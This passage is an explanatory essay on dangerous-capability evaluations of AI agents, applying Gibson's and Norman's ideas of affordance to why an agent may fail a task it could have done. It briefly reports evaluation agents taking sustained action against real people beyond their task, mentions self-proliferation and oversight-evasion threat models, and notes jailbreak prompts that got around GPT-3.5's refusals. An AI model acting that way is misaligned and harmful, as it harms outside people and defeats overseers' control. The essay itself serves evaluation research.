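# What an AI agent could do and what it attempts: action possibilities in dangerous-capability evaluations

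## What dangerous-capability evaluations test

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system can do things that would help a person cause serious harm, or would let the system cause such harm without a person directing it. They usually cover breaking into computer networks, practical help with biological weapons, operating for long periods without supervision, and AI research. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests, often before a developer releases a new model, and the results inform decisions about whether to release it and with what safeguards.

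Many of the tests now give an AI agent a practical task. The agent receives a goal and some tools in a simulated setting, works alone for many steps, and gets a score. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, since the agent did the task. A low score is harder to interpret because the agent may have lacked the skill, or it may have overlooked something in its surroundings that would have worked. The difference between what a setting makes possible and what someone in it perceives is familiar from the work of the psychologist James Gibson and the design theorist Donald Norman.

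### An ordinary agent test

A model is a computer program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that turns inputs into outputs. A language model turns text into more text. To let it do tasks such as booking a flight, developers surround it with more software, called the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls it writes (such as a search for flights on a given date), returns the results and keeps a record of the steps so far. A model that runs in this loop, and can therefore act on its surroundings over many steps, is called an agent.

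Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes flight booking as an example. To test a flight-booking agent, evaluators first build an environment, which is everything the agent can act on. In this case, it is a copy of an airline's booking system with invented flights and customers. They then write a task, which consists of an instruction, such as moving a customer to a morning flight, and a condition for success. A run (Anthropic calls it a "trial") is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its transcript is the full log, including every message and tool call. When the run ends, a grader checks the result and assigns the score. The grader is often a short piece of code, but it can also be a second model or a person.

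An evaluation's result depends heavily on what the grader checks. In Anthropic's example, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, so the run fails if there is none, even if the agent told the customer that the new seat was theirs. A grader can also fail a run that serves the user well. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking problem, as its designers had written it, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that allowed a better solution for the user.

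An agent's actions usually vary between runs of the same task, so evaluators repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three runs, the chance of at least one success is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is about 42%. An airline would care about the chance that every run succeeds, because it needs an agent to be reliable. For a break-in, the chance of at least one success is usually more relevant, since an intruder who can try again needs to get in only once.

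An evaluation score reflects the model, scaffold and environment together. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) accordingly includes the system's version, its tools and its limits on text or queries in its description of an evaluation. The same model may score differently if any of these changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, calls for evaluation reports to document the configuration, the environment, the success criteria and the elicitation, meaning the work evaluators do to bring out a system's best performance.

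### What evaluators look for, and who they are

Dangerous-capability evaluations have the same parts but use a different sort of task. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, gives an early list of nine capabilities to look for. Some are plainly offensive, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, or helping to obtain or build a weapon. Others would matter most if a system escaped human control. "Self-proliferation", for instance, covers breaking out of the local environment, earning money, buying computing power with it and running further AI systems. The list includes AI development because a model that can build or adapt other models could produce dangerous ones, or help people produce them faster.

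Later lists are shorter but similar. The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act, requires them to assess four risks in every case. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation.

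Some dangerous-capability evaluations don't involve agents. For biology, evaluators often use sets of expert questions. On one such set, the Virology Capabilities Test, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 23.8% for Code World Model, a coding model, 22.0% for human experts, and 40.7% for the strongest comparison model. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without help from an AI system. But when the concern is what a system could do by itself, letting it act is a much better test than asking it questions.

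Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from the hardest range this government body had built. Two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. The successful agents found ways in that nobody had planted, and the range's designers could not have listed in advance every action that would work.

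Shevlane and colleagues say that developers, outside researchers and independent auditors should all test models for dangerous capabilities. Developers know their own models best and have the deepest access to them. Outside researchers can explore properties that the developer has not thought of, and independent auditors can judge whether a model is safe to release. In 2023 there was almost no independent auditing. The main example was ARC Evals, a team that tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. That team is now the non-profit METR, which has published tasks, software and guidelines for measuring dangerous autonomous capabilities.

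Dangerous-capability evaluations carry risks of their own. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The evaluators had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, then resumed most evaluations around the start of October. Restricting what an agent can reach makes a test safer but also removes actions that a real attacker could take.

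### What depends on the result

Shevlane and colleagues propose that evaluation results inform decisions about whether and how to train a model, whether and how to deploy it, what to report to outsiders, and how heavily to guard it. A worrying result might lead the developer to delay a training run or release the model to fewer people.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. It also reports that several companies released models that year with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although the companies had no proof that they would.

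Most such commitments are voluntary, but the EU has made some duties binding. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information from developers and access to their models, or have models recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Although these commitments and duties depend on capability assessments, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists how far such assessments can be relied upon for risk decisions as an unsolved question.

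### Capability and propensity

A system may be able to do something but rarely do it. Evaluators therefore distinguish its capability, what it can do under stated conditions, from its propensity, what it tends to do among the things it can do. In safety testing, this distinction goes back to Shevlane and colleagues, who divided evaluations for extreme risks into those that test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and those that test whether it has the propensity to apply them harmfully, which they called alignment evaluations.

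One practical reason to measure capability separately is that a model with no harmful tendencies can still do damage if someone with harmful intentions uses it. Shevlane and colleagues proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Under this rule, a developer who wants to rely on a model's good behaviour needs very strong evidence of it, which is hard to get. For example, a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown.

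The distinction between capabilities and propensities is now standard. The first edition of the research agenda *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) holds that evaluators must assess dangerous capabilities to understand certain hazards, and propensities to judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. For loss of control, the capabilities include evading oversight and acquiring money or computing power, and the propensities are how often and why systems use those abilities against their developers' preferences. The 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues) keeps the distinction but calls assessing propensities "also useful" rather than "necessary". Both editions acknowledge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

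Evaluations rely on capability partly because propensity depends so much on circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about agents that deal with other organisations' agents. A company can test what its own agent tends to do with simulated partners, but the real ones may behave differently, and they change over time. A company that knows less about the conditions of use has to rely more on evaluating what the agent is able to do.

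Tests measure capability only indirectly. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. A score records only whether the agent succeeded, not whether it tried. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills and little inclination to manipulate anyone. This system will probably do badly on a persuasion task, and an evaluator who saw only the score could mistake it for a poor communicator. The paper supports this with experiments on four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance.

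So an agent can score low on a capability test for reasons other than a lack of capability. It may be disinclined to do the task, or there may be a more mundane cause, as in the following hypothetical example.

### The lost record

An agent works in a simulated office network with a few computers, a shared file server and a customer database. One customer's record has disappeared from the database, and the agent must restore it. At the end of the run, grading code checks whether the record is back with the right contents.

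A backup containing the record is in a folder on the file server. The agent's account has permission to read that folder and write to the database. An agent that opened the folder, found the record in the backup and copied it to the database would pass. In this run, the agent searches the database, reads some logs, tries a repair command that has no effect, and eventually reports that it cannot recover the record. It never opens the folder. The grader finds no record in the database and gives a score of zero.

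The task is harmless, but it involves much the same work an intruder has to do in a real network: looking around, finding out what the account can reach, and using that access. An evaluator might well start with a task like this to test whether an agent can find its way through an unfamiliar system.

The task is not broken either, which is the first thing to check. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task or its grader is most often at fault. In one benchmark, the instructions for some tasks didn't say where to put a script, but the grader checked only one location, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. Anthropic recommends creating a reference solution, a worked answer that passes the grader. The evaluators did this here by using the agent's own account to open the folder and copy the record into the database, which earned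 full marks.

The evaluators therefore know that there was a way to succeed and that the agent had all the access it needed to take it. They also know from the transcript that the agent did not take it. Does the failure show that the agent could not do the task, or only that it did not try what would have worked?

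## Two meanings of "affordance" in Gibson and Norman

In the lost-record task, the agent could have restored the record at any point in the run, although it never opened the folder. James Gibson coined "affordance" for possibilities of this kind, which exist whether or not anyone notices them. Donald Norman brought the word into design in 1988 and used it largely for actions that a person perceives as possible. Both uses are still common, and a reader who mixes them up may mistake an action that nobody noticed for one that was never possible. Many AI policy texts use the word in a third sense, for the tools, permissions and access that people give an AI system.

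### What an environment offers an animal

Gibson studied visual perception, and his best-known account of affordances is *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his last book, *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). He defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill", so they include dangers as well as benefits. A cliff edge affords falling off, and a knife affords both cutting and being cut.

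Gibson's first detailed example is the ground. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but what counts as large or rigid enough depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. If a surface with these properties is also knee-high, it affords sitting. Knee height is relative to the sitter, so a good seat for an adult may be too high for a small child. The surface's colour and texture do not matter, and it can be a rock ledge or a couch.

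Ecologists use the word "niche" for how a species lives, as distinct from where it lives, and Gibson suggested that a niche is a set of affordances. In his account, the environment offered these possibilities before there were any animals, and there may be niches that no animal has occupied yet. Norman, in *Affordances and Design*, accepts this part of the theory and suspects that nobody knows all the affordances of even everyday objects. Gibson's example is a stone, which can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum. None of these uses excludes the others, and whoever put the stone there need not have intended any of them.

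An affordance also stays the same when the animal's needs change. Gibson made this point against the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who held that a postbox invites action only from someone with a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox affords posting letters all the time, to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal system. Having a letter to post makes a person attend to the postbox more, but doesn't change what it affords. By the same reasoning, the backup in the lost-record task would afford copying even to an agent whose job was to book meeting rooms, if it had the same access and skills.

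Gibson was most interested in how animals perceive affordances. He thought they usually do so directly, without first registering shapes and sizes and then working out what to do with them. Many psychologists reject that claim, but affordances can exist unnoticed whether or not it is true. Gibson also described cases of misperceived affordances. In an experiment by Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, a sturdy sheet of glass extended over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not go out on it, though it would have held them. Adults make the opposite mistake when they take a closed glass door for an open doorway and walk into it.

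### Warren's stairs

If affordances depend on the body, they should be measurable in units of the body. The psychologist William Warren measured them this way for stairs in 1984. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) lists his experiments as the first published specifically on affordances.

Warren showed steps of different heights to a group of short people and a group of tall people and asked whether they could climb them. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (2018), he then looked for the critical height, the one that participants judged climbable half the time. It was higher for the tall group, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided each group's critical height by its leg length. People judged a step climbable if it was lower than about 0.88 times their own leg length, which is about 70 centimetres for someone with 80-centimetre legs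 and about 79 for someone with 90-centimetre legs.

Warren also had a model of the leg that predicted where the limit should be:

*R*c = *L* + *L*u − *L*l

Here *R*c is the critical height of the step (its "riser"), *L* is the length of the whole leg, *L*u that of the upper leg and *L*l that of the lower leg. A standing person's hip is one leg length above the floor. If the person could lift one thigh until it pointed straight up, the knee would be an upper leg's length above the hip, and the foot would hang a lower leg's length below the knee. The foot can't reach a step higher than that. This limit is less than the length of the whole leg if the lower leg is longer than the upper.

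The ratio of riser height to leg length also has a best value, at which climbing a given vertical distance takes the least energy. *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) describes the work of climbing as a U-shaped curve, in which steps that are too low or too high take extra effort.

These results are good evidence that people see stairs in relation to their own bodies, but weaker evidence that people notice possible actions without being prompted. Warren told his participants which action to consider, and it was one they had performed all their lives. Someone who can accurately judge whether a ledge is climbable when asked may still walk past it without thinking of climbing. Similarly, nobody had asked the agent in the lost-record task whether it could read the folder.

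### Independent of noticing, not of the actor

Gibson wrote that an affordance is "neither an objective property nor a subjective property", or that it is both, because it is a fact about the environment and about the animal's behaviour. The common simplification that Gibson's affordances are objective and Norman's are subjective is therefore wrong about Gibson.

The simplification treats as one question whether an affordance depends on being noticed and whether it depends on who the actor is. Gibson clearly holds that an affordance exists whether or not anybody notices it. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, cover both questions in a short list of properties drawn from Gibson's text. An affordance exists relative to what a particular actor is able to do, it does not depend on that actor's ability to perceive it, and it does not change with the actor's needs and goals. Gaver's example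 is a cat door, which affords passage to a cat but not to Gaver. The cat door is equally real for both, and a person's failure to get through it has nothing to do with perception.

What an actor can do depends on skill as well as body size. Gibson wrote that a lake may afford swimming, but only to an animal equipped for it "by nature or by learning". Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, pooled six studies of infants walking down slopes and found an effect of practice. They estimated the slope that each of 178 infants could walk down half the time. Age explained 41% of the variation in this slope between infants, while walking experience explained 60%.

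This matters for the reference solution in the lost-record task because the evaluators carried it out with the agent's access but their own skill. An agent with the same account that could not write a valid database command would lack the affordance in Gibson's sense.

Gibson's followers still disagree about what an affordance is. The view that OECS describes as standard, which Michael Turvey and colleagues set out in 1981, is that affordances are dispositions of objects, as fragility is a disposition of glass. A stair is climbable, an animal has the matching ability to climb, and together they produce climbing. Others, including Thomas Stoffregen and Anthony Chemero, treat affordances as belonging to the animal and its environment together. Neither side thinks that an affordance exists only in someone's mind. One of Chemero's objections to the first view is that a disposition always shows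 itself in the right circumstances, whereas an animal can try to use an affordance and fail, as when people stumble on stairs they can climb. Whichever side is right, the objection is a good reason not to treat one failed attempt as proof that an action was impossible.

### Norman's doors and his later correction

Norman spent a sabbatical in Cambridge, England, in the late 1980s, struggling with British water taps, light switches and doors. Unlike Gibson, he wanted to know how people manage to use the tens of thousands of objects around them, many of which they will encounter only once. His answer was that the appearance of a well-designed object provides most of the clues. This became a theme of *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), the book that introduced designers to affordances.

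That book defines affordances as "the perceived and actual properties of the thing", mainly those that determine how someone could use it. An endnote adds that affordances result from people's mental interpretation of things, based on what they already know. McGrenere and Ho quote both passages and point out how far this account is from Gibson's. For Gibson, an affordance does not depend on the actor's knowledge or culture, although the actor's ability to perceive it may.

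A door with no handle and no push plate illustrates the difference. Someone who has never used it can't tell which way it opens. In Gibson's sense, the door affords opening to anybody able to push it. In the sense Norman used in his 1988 book, it doesn't afford opening until something about it indicates what to do.

Norman later accepted much of the blame for the confusion. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) says he had been talking about perceived affordances, "which are not at all the same as real ones", and would change the wording throughout if he revised the book. He wrote the piece after losing patience with an online discussion in which designers spoke of putting an affordance on a screen when they had drawn an icon. A user with a mouse can click anywhere on the screen, with or without the icon. The icon shows where a click will do something useful. To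 change the real affordance, a designer would have to, for example, lock the mouse button whenever the cursor was in the wrong place.

Designers still needed a word for the icon, and Norman supplied one in his column *Signifiers, not affordances* (2008). A signifier is any perceivable cue that someone can interpret, whether intended or not. His example is a traveller who runs onto a railway platform and finds no train. If people are standing about, the train has probably not arrived yet, and if the platform is empty, it has probably left. The crowd is a useful cue, though nobody arranged it as a signal and it is not entirely reliable. The revised edition of his book, *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), adds that signifiers can mislead, sometimes deliberately. Some designers use misleading signifiers to keep unqualified people from operating a device, and in games, finding out what is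 real is part of the challenge.

By then Norman was also using "affordance" on its own much as Gibson had. In a passage from the book quoted in taylor.town's *Affordances are Inconceivable*, he writes that a chair does not afford lifting to people too weak to lift it. His definition now includes the actor's abilities, which McGrenere and Ho had found missing from his first one.

### Physical constraints and conventions

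Perceived affordances are only part of Norman's explanation of how people know what to do. He also describes three kinds of constraint that narrow the choices.

A physical constraint makes an action impossible. For example, a user cannot move the cursor off the edge of the screen. A logical constraint lets a person work out what must be the case. If a program asks for clicks on five locations and only four are visible, the user can infer that the fifth is out of view and scroll down to find it. A cultural constraint is a convention that a group of people has learned. Dragging a scroll bar down moves the text up, but computers don't have to work this way. Some early designs did the opposite, and they would confuse people today only because the present convention became standard.

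All three have counterparts in the lost-record task. File permissions act as a physical constraint, because the operating system blocks an account from opening files it lacks permission to read. If the customer numbers run from 1 to 500 and 212 is missing, a reader can infer that a record once existed and may survive elsewhere. The folder name "backups" means something only to a reader who has learned how people name folders.

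The difference between physical constraints and conventions is especially important in a test. Norman observes that people can violate a logical or cultural constraint but cannot ignore a physical one. Suppose the evaluators had written "do not use the file server" in the task's instructions and left the permissions unchanged. An obedient agent would not use the server, but the folder would still afford reading. Finding out what an environment makes possible for an agent therefore requires checking what the software enforces as well as the instructions.

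Norman and his critics disagree about how affordances apply to software. In 1999 he treated the scroll bar as a convention and said that affordances play a relatively minor role on screens, because the available physical actions are much the same in every program. McGrenere and Ho answer that scrolling is an affordance that programmers built into the software, and that only the sign for it is a convention. Their account works better for a computer network. The command that copies a file has an arbitrary name, but it does copy the file, and an agent could do fewer things on a system without such a command.

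### Why designers care about what people perceive

Norman's preference for perceived affordances makes sense for a designer. The people who build a ticket machine already know what it can do, but a passenger who does not find the refund button gets no refund, even if the button works. In Norman's view, designers of screen interfaces have another reason to focus on perception, because the keyboard, mouse and display come with the computer and designers can mostly influence only what the user perceives.

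Norman also thought that designers should watch people to find out what they perceive. He complained that people argued about what an icon "affords" without data, although observing three to five people doing real activities would be enough for most purposes. A sample of that size can reveal that a button is hard to find, but it is much less suited to showing that nobody will ever find it.

McGrenere and Ho think that this emphasis has a drawback even in design. They distinguish a product's usefulness, which depends on what people can do with it, from its usability, which depends partly on how clearly it conveys those possibilities. Even a clear program is no use to someone if it lacks the function they need. They think the field of human–computer interaction had concentrated on usability and neglected usefulness.

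Security is another reason to look beyond what most users perceive. Norman mentions that designers sometimes include "back doors" for maintainers and prefer that ordinary users not know about them. Such a back door makes no practical difference to ordinary users, but an intruder who finds it can still use it.

### Gaver's four cases

William Gaver, a researcher at Rank Xerox in Cambridge, had already separated the two ideas in 1991. He asked whether an action is possible and, independently, whether perceptual information suggests it, which gives four combinations. For an agent that works through text, the nearest equivalent of perceptual information is the text it has received, such as its instructions, lists of files and the results of earlier commands. The table illustrates the four combinations with versions of the lost-record task.

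| | The action is possible | The action is not possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Information suggests it** | *Perceptible affordance.* A list of files shows a folder named "backups". The account can read it, and the record is inside. | *False affordance.* The help text describes a repair command as restoring lost records. The command has no effect. |
| **No information suggests it** | *Hidden affordance.* The backup is in a readable folder that appears in nothing the agent has received. | *Correct rejection.* Another computer holds no copy of the record. Nothing suggests that it does, and the agent does not look there. |

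The agent in the original run seems to have encountered a false affordance when it tried the repair command. Whether it also encountered a perceptible or a hidden one depends on whether the folder's name ever appeared in the text it received. The score does not record this, but the transcript would show it.

It would not settle whether the agent noticed the name. Gaver's table sorts actions by the information available, and he treats actual perception as a separate matter that depends on the observer's culture, experience and intentions, so a perceptible action may go unperceived. If the list had four hundred folders, an agent could receive the right name and overlook it. McGrenere and Ho make the same distinction. Norman's perceived affordances include false ones, which a person wrongly believes exist, and exclude perceptible ones that the person has overlooked.

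People can also discover hidden affordances, but Gaver says that they have to infer them from other evidence, as when they know that a key turns in a lock without seeing the lock's workings. Similarly, an agent that has seen no backup folder might reason that most companies keep backups and look for one.

Gaver introduced the term "sequential affordances" for cases in which acting on one perceptible affordance produces information about the next. His example is a door with a lever handle. From a distance the handle looks graspable, but nothing shows that it turns. Someone who grasps it and presses down slightly can feel it move. Once the handle is fully down, pulling is the natural thing to do, and the pull shows whether the door opens.

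The successful route in the lost-record task has the same form. Listing the contents of the file server reveals the folder, opening the folder reveals the backup, and reading the backup reveals the record, which the agent can then copy into the database. At the start of the run, everything after the first step may be hidden. An agent that never lists the server's contents misses the whole sequence, even if it could have handled every later step. A single command can move an action from the hidden cell to the perceptible cell, so a classification has to specify when in the run it applies.

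Some ecological psychologists would object to the term "hidden affordance". The argument resurfaced in May 2026 in the comments on *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a blog post on Gibson's chapter which concludes that affordances must exist independently of the organism and that there must be information for them. One commenter replied that affordances and information overlap only in part. The response was that a feature nobody can perceive, such as a patch of ground being more slippery than it looks, may still matter for action but should not be called an affordance, because it plays no part in the animal's psychology.

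Gibson's chapter gives some support to each side. He described dangers that are sometimes hidden, such as a shark under calm water, but he also called the availability of information the central question of his theory. The choice of name makes little difference when interpreting a failed test, because a readable backup would still have restored the record, and an agent could have found it by looking.

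### Criticisms and what a Gibsonian can reply

McGrenere and Ho wanted to return to something close to Gibson's definition, which they found the field no longer followed consistently. They reviewed 19 papers on human–computer interaction that used the word "affordance". Eight followed Gibson, six followed Norman's original usage, and five matched neither.

McGrenere and Ho also object to Gaver's term "false affordance". If a door looks as though it opens but does not, the information is false and the affordance does not exist. Gibson would have agreed, since he spoke of "misinformation" in such cases. The term is harmless as long as it means an action that seems possible but is not. McGrenere and Ho also take a more troublesome point from Gibson, that picking up misinformation is hard to distinguish from failing to pick up information. A man who walks into a glass door may have seen an open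 doorway, or he may not have seen the glass. Similarly, an agent that reports "no backup exists" may have been misled, or it may never have looked.

McGrenere and Ho mainly criticize Gibson for treating affordances as all or nothing. In his account, a stair that someone can climb only with great difficulty counts as climbable, just like an easy one. They propose two scales instead, one for how easy the action is and one for how clear the information about it is. A designer should try to improve both.

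A Gibsonian can accept this without giving up much. McGrenere and Ho themselves say that Gibson's writing only implies the all-or-nothing view, and Warren had already measured which stairs take the least effort to climb. Franchak and Adolph go further and replace the yes-or-no boundary with a curve that shows how the chance of success changes with the environment. In one example, a narrow-shouldered woman and a broad-shouldered man walked through doorways of different widths, and succeeded if they got through without turning their shoulders. The woman succeeded half the time at 46.6 centimetres, and the man at 55.2. Each sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at widths slightly above or below those.

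The curve still describes what is possible, not what anyone believes, and Franchak and Adolph treat whether an observer perceives an affordance as a separate matter. Their approach does not capture everything that McGrenere and Ho wanted, because the probability of success does not measure effort. A person may be certain to reach the top of a staircase and still find the climb exhausting. But the approach makes the idea of an affordance easier to test, and it shows how misleading a few attempts can be. Someone with a 20% chance of success who makes two independent attempts will fail both 64% of the time.

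Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) make a more radical criticism in *Affordances in HCI*. They argue that Gibson's theory deals with animals in natural surroundings, where an animal's abilities change slowly through evolution, growth and long practice, whereas people can change theirs in seconds by picking up a different tool. Gibson's framework treats a tool as one more object in the environment, which they think leaves out what is distinctive about technology. They conclude that extending his concept will not work and that it needs a new foundation, in which affordances are possibilities for action that arise between a person, a tool and the surroundings.

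Kaptelinin and Nardi divide what a tool makes possible into "handling affordances", the ways a person can operate it, and "effecter affordances", what it can do to something else. A person may understand one without the other. The owner of an alarm clock may know that it can wake them at six but have no idea which buttons to press, while anybody faced with an obscure dialogue box can see how to tick the boxes but not what will happen afterwards. Kaptelinin and Nardi also add "learning affordances", such as help screens, because many tools are unusable until somebody explains them. Shoelaces, for example, hold a shoe on well, but a child could not work out the knot by looking at the laces.

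A Gibsonian could fairly reply that the definition already covers tools. Gibson described a chimpanzee using a stick to rake in a banana from outside its cage, and he called the stick an extension of the arm. If affordances depend on what the actor can do, then picking up a stick gives the chimpanzee new ones, and the definition allows them to change quickly. Gibson also wrote that a postbox affords posting letters only where there is a postal system, so he did not leave out culture altogether. Kaptelinin and Nardi keep the general idea of an affordance as a possibility for action that depends on both the actor and the world.

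The reply is less convincing about how people come to know what a tool can do. Direct perception may explain how someone sees that a ledge will bear their weight, but it explains poorly how people know what shoelaces can do. It works even less well for the command line, the text-only way of operating a computer that many agents use. McGrenere and Ho note that a command line often tells its user little or nothing about the available options. Experts like it anyway because they have already memorised the commands. An agent in the lost-record task might fail to restore the record because it knows that the database accepts new records but not how to write the command for adding one, or because it knows the command but never connects it with the backup on the file server.

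## What it means to say that an AI agent could do something

If the evaluators in the lost-record task say that the agent could have restored the record, they may mean that its account had the necessary access, that the agent had the necessary skill, or that it would have succeeded if it had tried something else. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, an agent with full access may not know how to write to a database, and a skilled agent may never try the right folder.

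### Capability and access

In November 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* for auditors who have to judge whether a system is safe to train or release. The paper sets out terms that relate what an AI system can do to what it has access to. It defines a system's "available affordances" as the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world, such as an internet connection.

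A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any set of affordances. For example, nobody can talk to a trained chatbot while it is stored on a disk, but it still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation because it would do so if someone loaded and ran it.

*Contextual capabilities* are what a system could do right now with the affordances it has. A system may be able to browse the web, but without an internet connection, browsing is not one of its contextual capabilities.

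*Reachable capabilities* also include what the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues imagined a model, such as GPT-4, that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Adding them is a reachable capability of this model rather than a contextual one, because the model can find and use an online calculator.

Let *C*(*a*) be the set of things a system could do with affordances *a*. Its contextual capabilities are *C*(*a*) for the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities are the union of *C*(*a*) over every set of affordances it could get to from its current situation, and its absolute capabilities are the union over every conceivable set. Every contextual capability is therefore also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute.

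Sharkey and colleagues also include propensities, in the usual sense. Their example is GPT-3.5, which usually declined to write abusive text, but people showed that it could by using "jailbreak" prompts worded to get around its refusals.

This vocabulary helps an auditor see risks that a system's present behaviour does not reveal. A language model in training on a fixed body of text can only output predictions, so its contextual capabilities stay very limited, even though its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. Connecting the finished model to the internet expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend auditing any decision that would widen a system's affordances, even if the model stays the same.

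Reachable capabilities resemble Gaver's sequential affordances, in which acting on one possibility leads to the next. But someone who presses a door handle learns how the door already worked, whereas the model that gets to the calculator gains, in Apollo's terms, a resource it did not have before. The lost-record task is closer to Gaver's case, because the agent's account could read the backup folder from the start. If the folder instead had a password that the agent could find in a readable settings file, finding it would give the agent access it had lacked. Restoring the record would then be a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

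The boundary is not always this clear. The calculator was already on the web and the model had web access, so one could equally say that the model had the calculator from the start and only had to navigate to it. The definitions don't specify how many steps away a resource can be and still count as available.

### Affordances that people grant

Sharkey and colleagues mostly discuss things that people can give or withhold, although the Apollo definition also mentions "opportunities", which could include Gibson's affordances. They say a system's affordances depend on how widely its developer distributes it, which interfaces and scaffolding it has, whether it learns online, and what guardrails surround it.

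Two AI systems might have the same internet connection when only one of them can write a valid web request. Sharkey and colleagues would say that both have the same affordance but different absolute capabilities. Gibson would say that the web affords browsing only to the system that can write the request. Some AI researchers use Gibson's sense, as in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025).

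Policy papers have tended to follow Apollo's 2023 definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo, repeat it almost word for word in a report on how people might lose control of advanced AI. They distinguish affordances from permissions, which are what a system is authorised to do with its affordances. For example, a system with access to a social media site might be able to read posts but lack permission to publish any. They recommend limiting both affordances and permissions to what the task requires.

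*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework for organisations that deploy agents, developed partly by the Singapore government's technology agency. Khoo, Foo and Lee cite Gaver but move further from Gibson's idea of an affordance. They describe affordances as properties of the external environment that make actions possible, but also count an agent's own components, including its language model, instructions and memory. They list internet access as a capability, whereas Sharkey and colleagues treat it as an affordance.

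These differences can mislead readers. When a policy paper says a system lacks the affordances for a cyberattack, it probably means nobody gave the system the tools. That is a weaker claim than saying the network has no flaw the system could exploit. "Granted resources" is a clearer name for tools, permissions and access, and it reserves "affordance" for Gibson's sense.

### Where an overlooked route goes

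In the Apollo framework, a system's behaviour depends on its capabilities, its propensities and its granted resources. An agent that never opens the backup folder is hard to classify under this framework. It has access to the folder, so the framework implies that it lacks a capability or has a propensity to do other things.

The agent may never have received any sign that the folder was there. If an evaluator attributes its failure to a lack of capability, they will conclude that it cannot recover lost records, even if it could have carried out every step. If they instead attribute the failure to propensity, they will conclude that the agent was disinclined to use the folder, much as GPT-3.5 was disinclined to write abusive text. But GPT-3.5 was refusing a request it had received, which makes the two cases different if the agent had no sign of the folder.

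A defender of the framework could reply that a propensity is any tendency to behave one way rather than another, whatever its cause, so a habit of not looking around is a propensity too. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it groups an agent that never saw the folder with one that saw it and decided to leave it alone, and the two call for different responses. Adding the folder's name to the instructions would probably help an agent that had missed it but do little for one that had decided against using it.

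Another option is to count noticing as a capability. This is right for some agents, since an agent that cannot navigate a file server lacks a skill that any intruder needs. It is less convincing for an agent that usually finds such folders but happened to miss this one.

The gap hardly matters for the purpose that Sharkey and colleagues had in mind. An auditor deciding whether to connect a system to the internet can reasonably make the cautious assumption that it will find whatever is within its reach. An evaluator who makes the same assumption about a failed test risks underestimating the agent, because they would treat its failure to find a route as evidence that it could not have taken that route.

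### Succeeding if it tried
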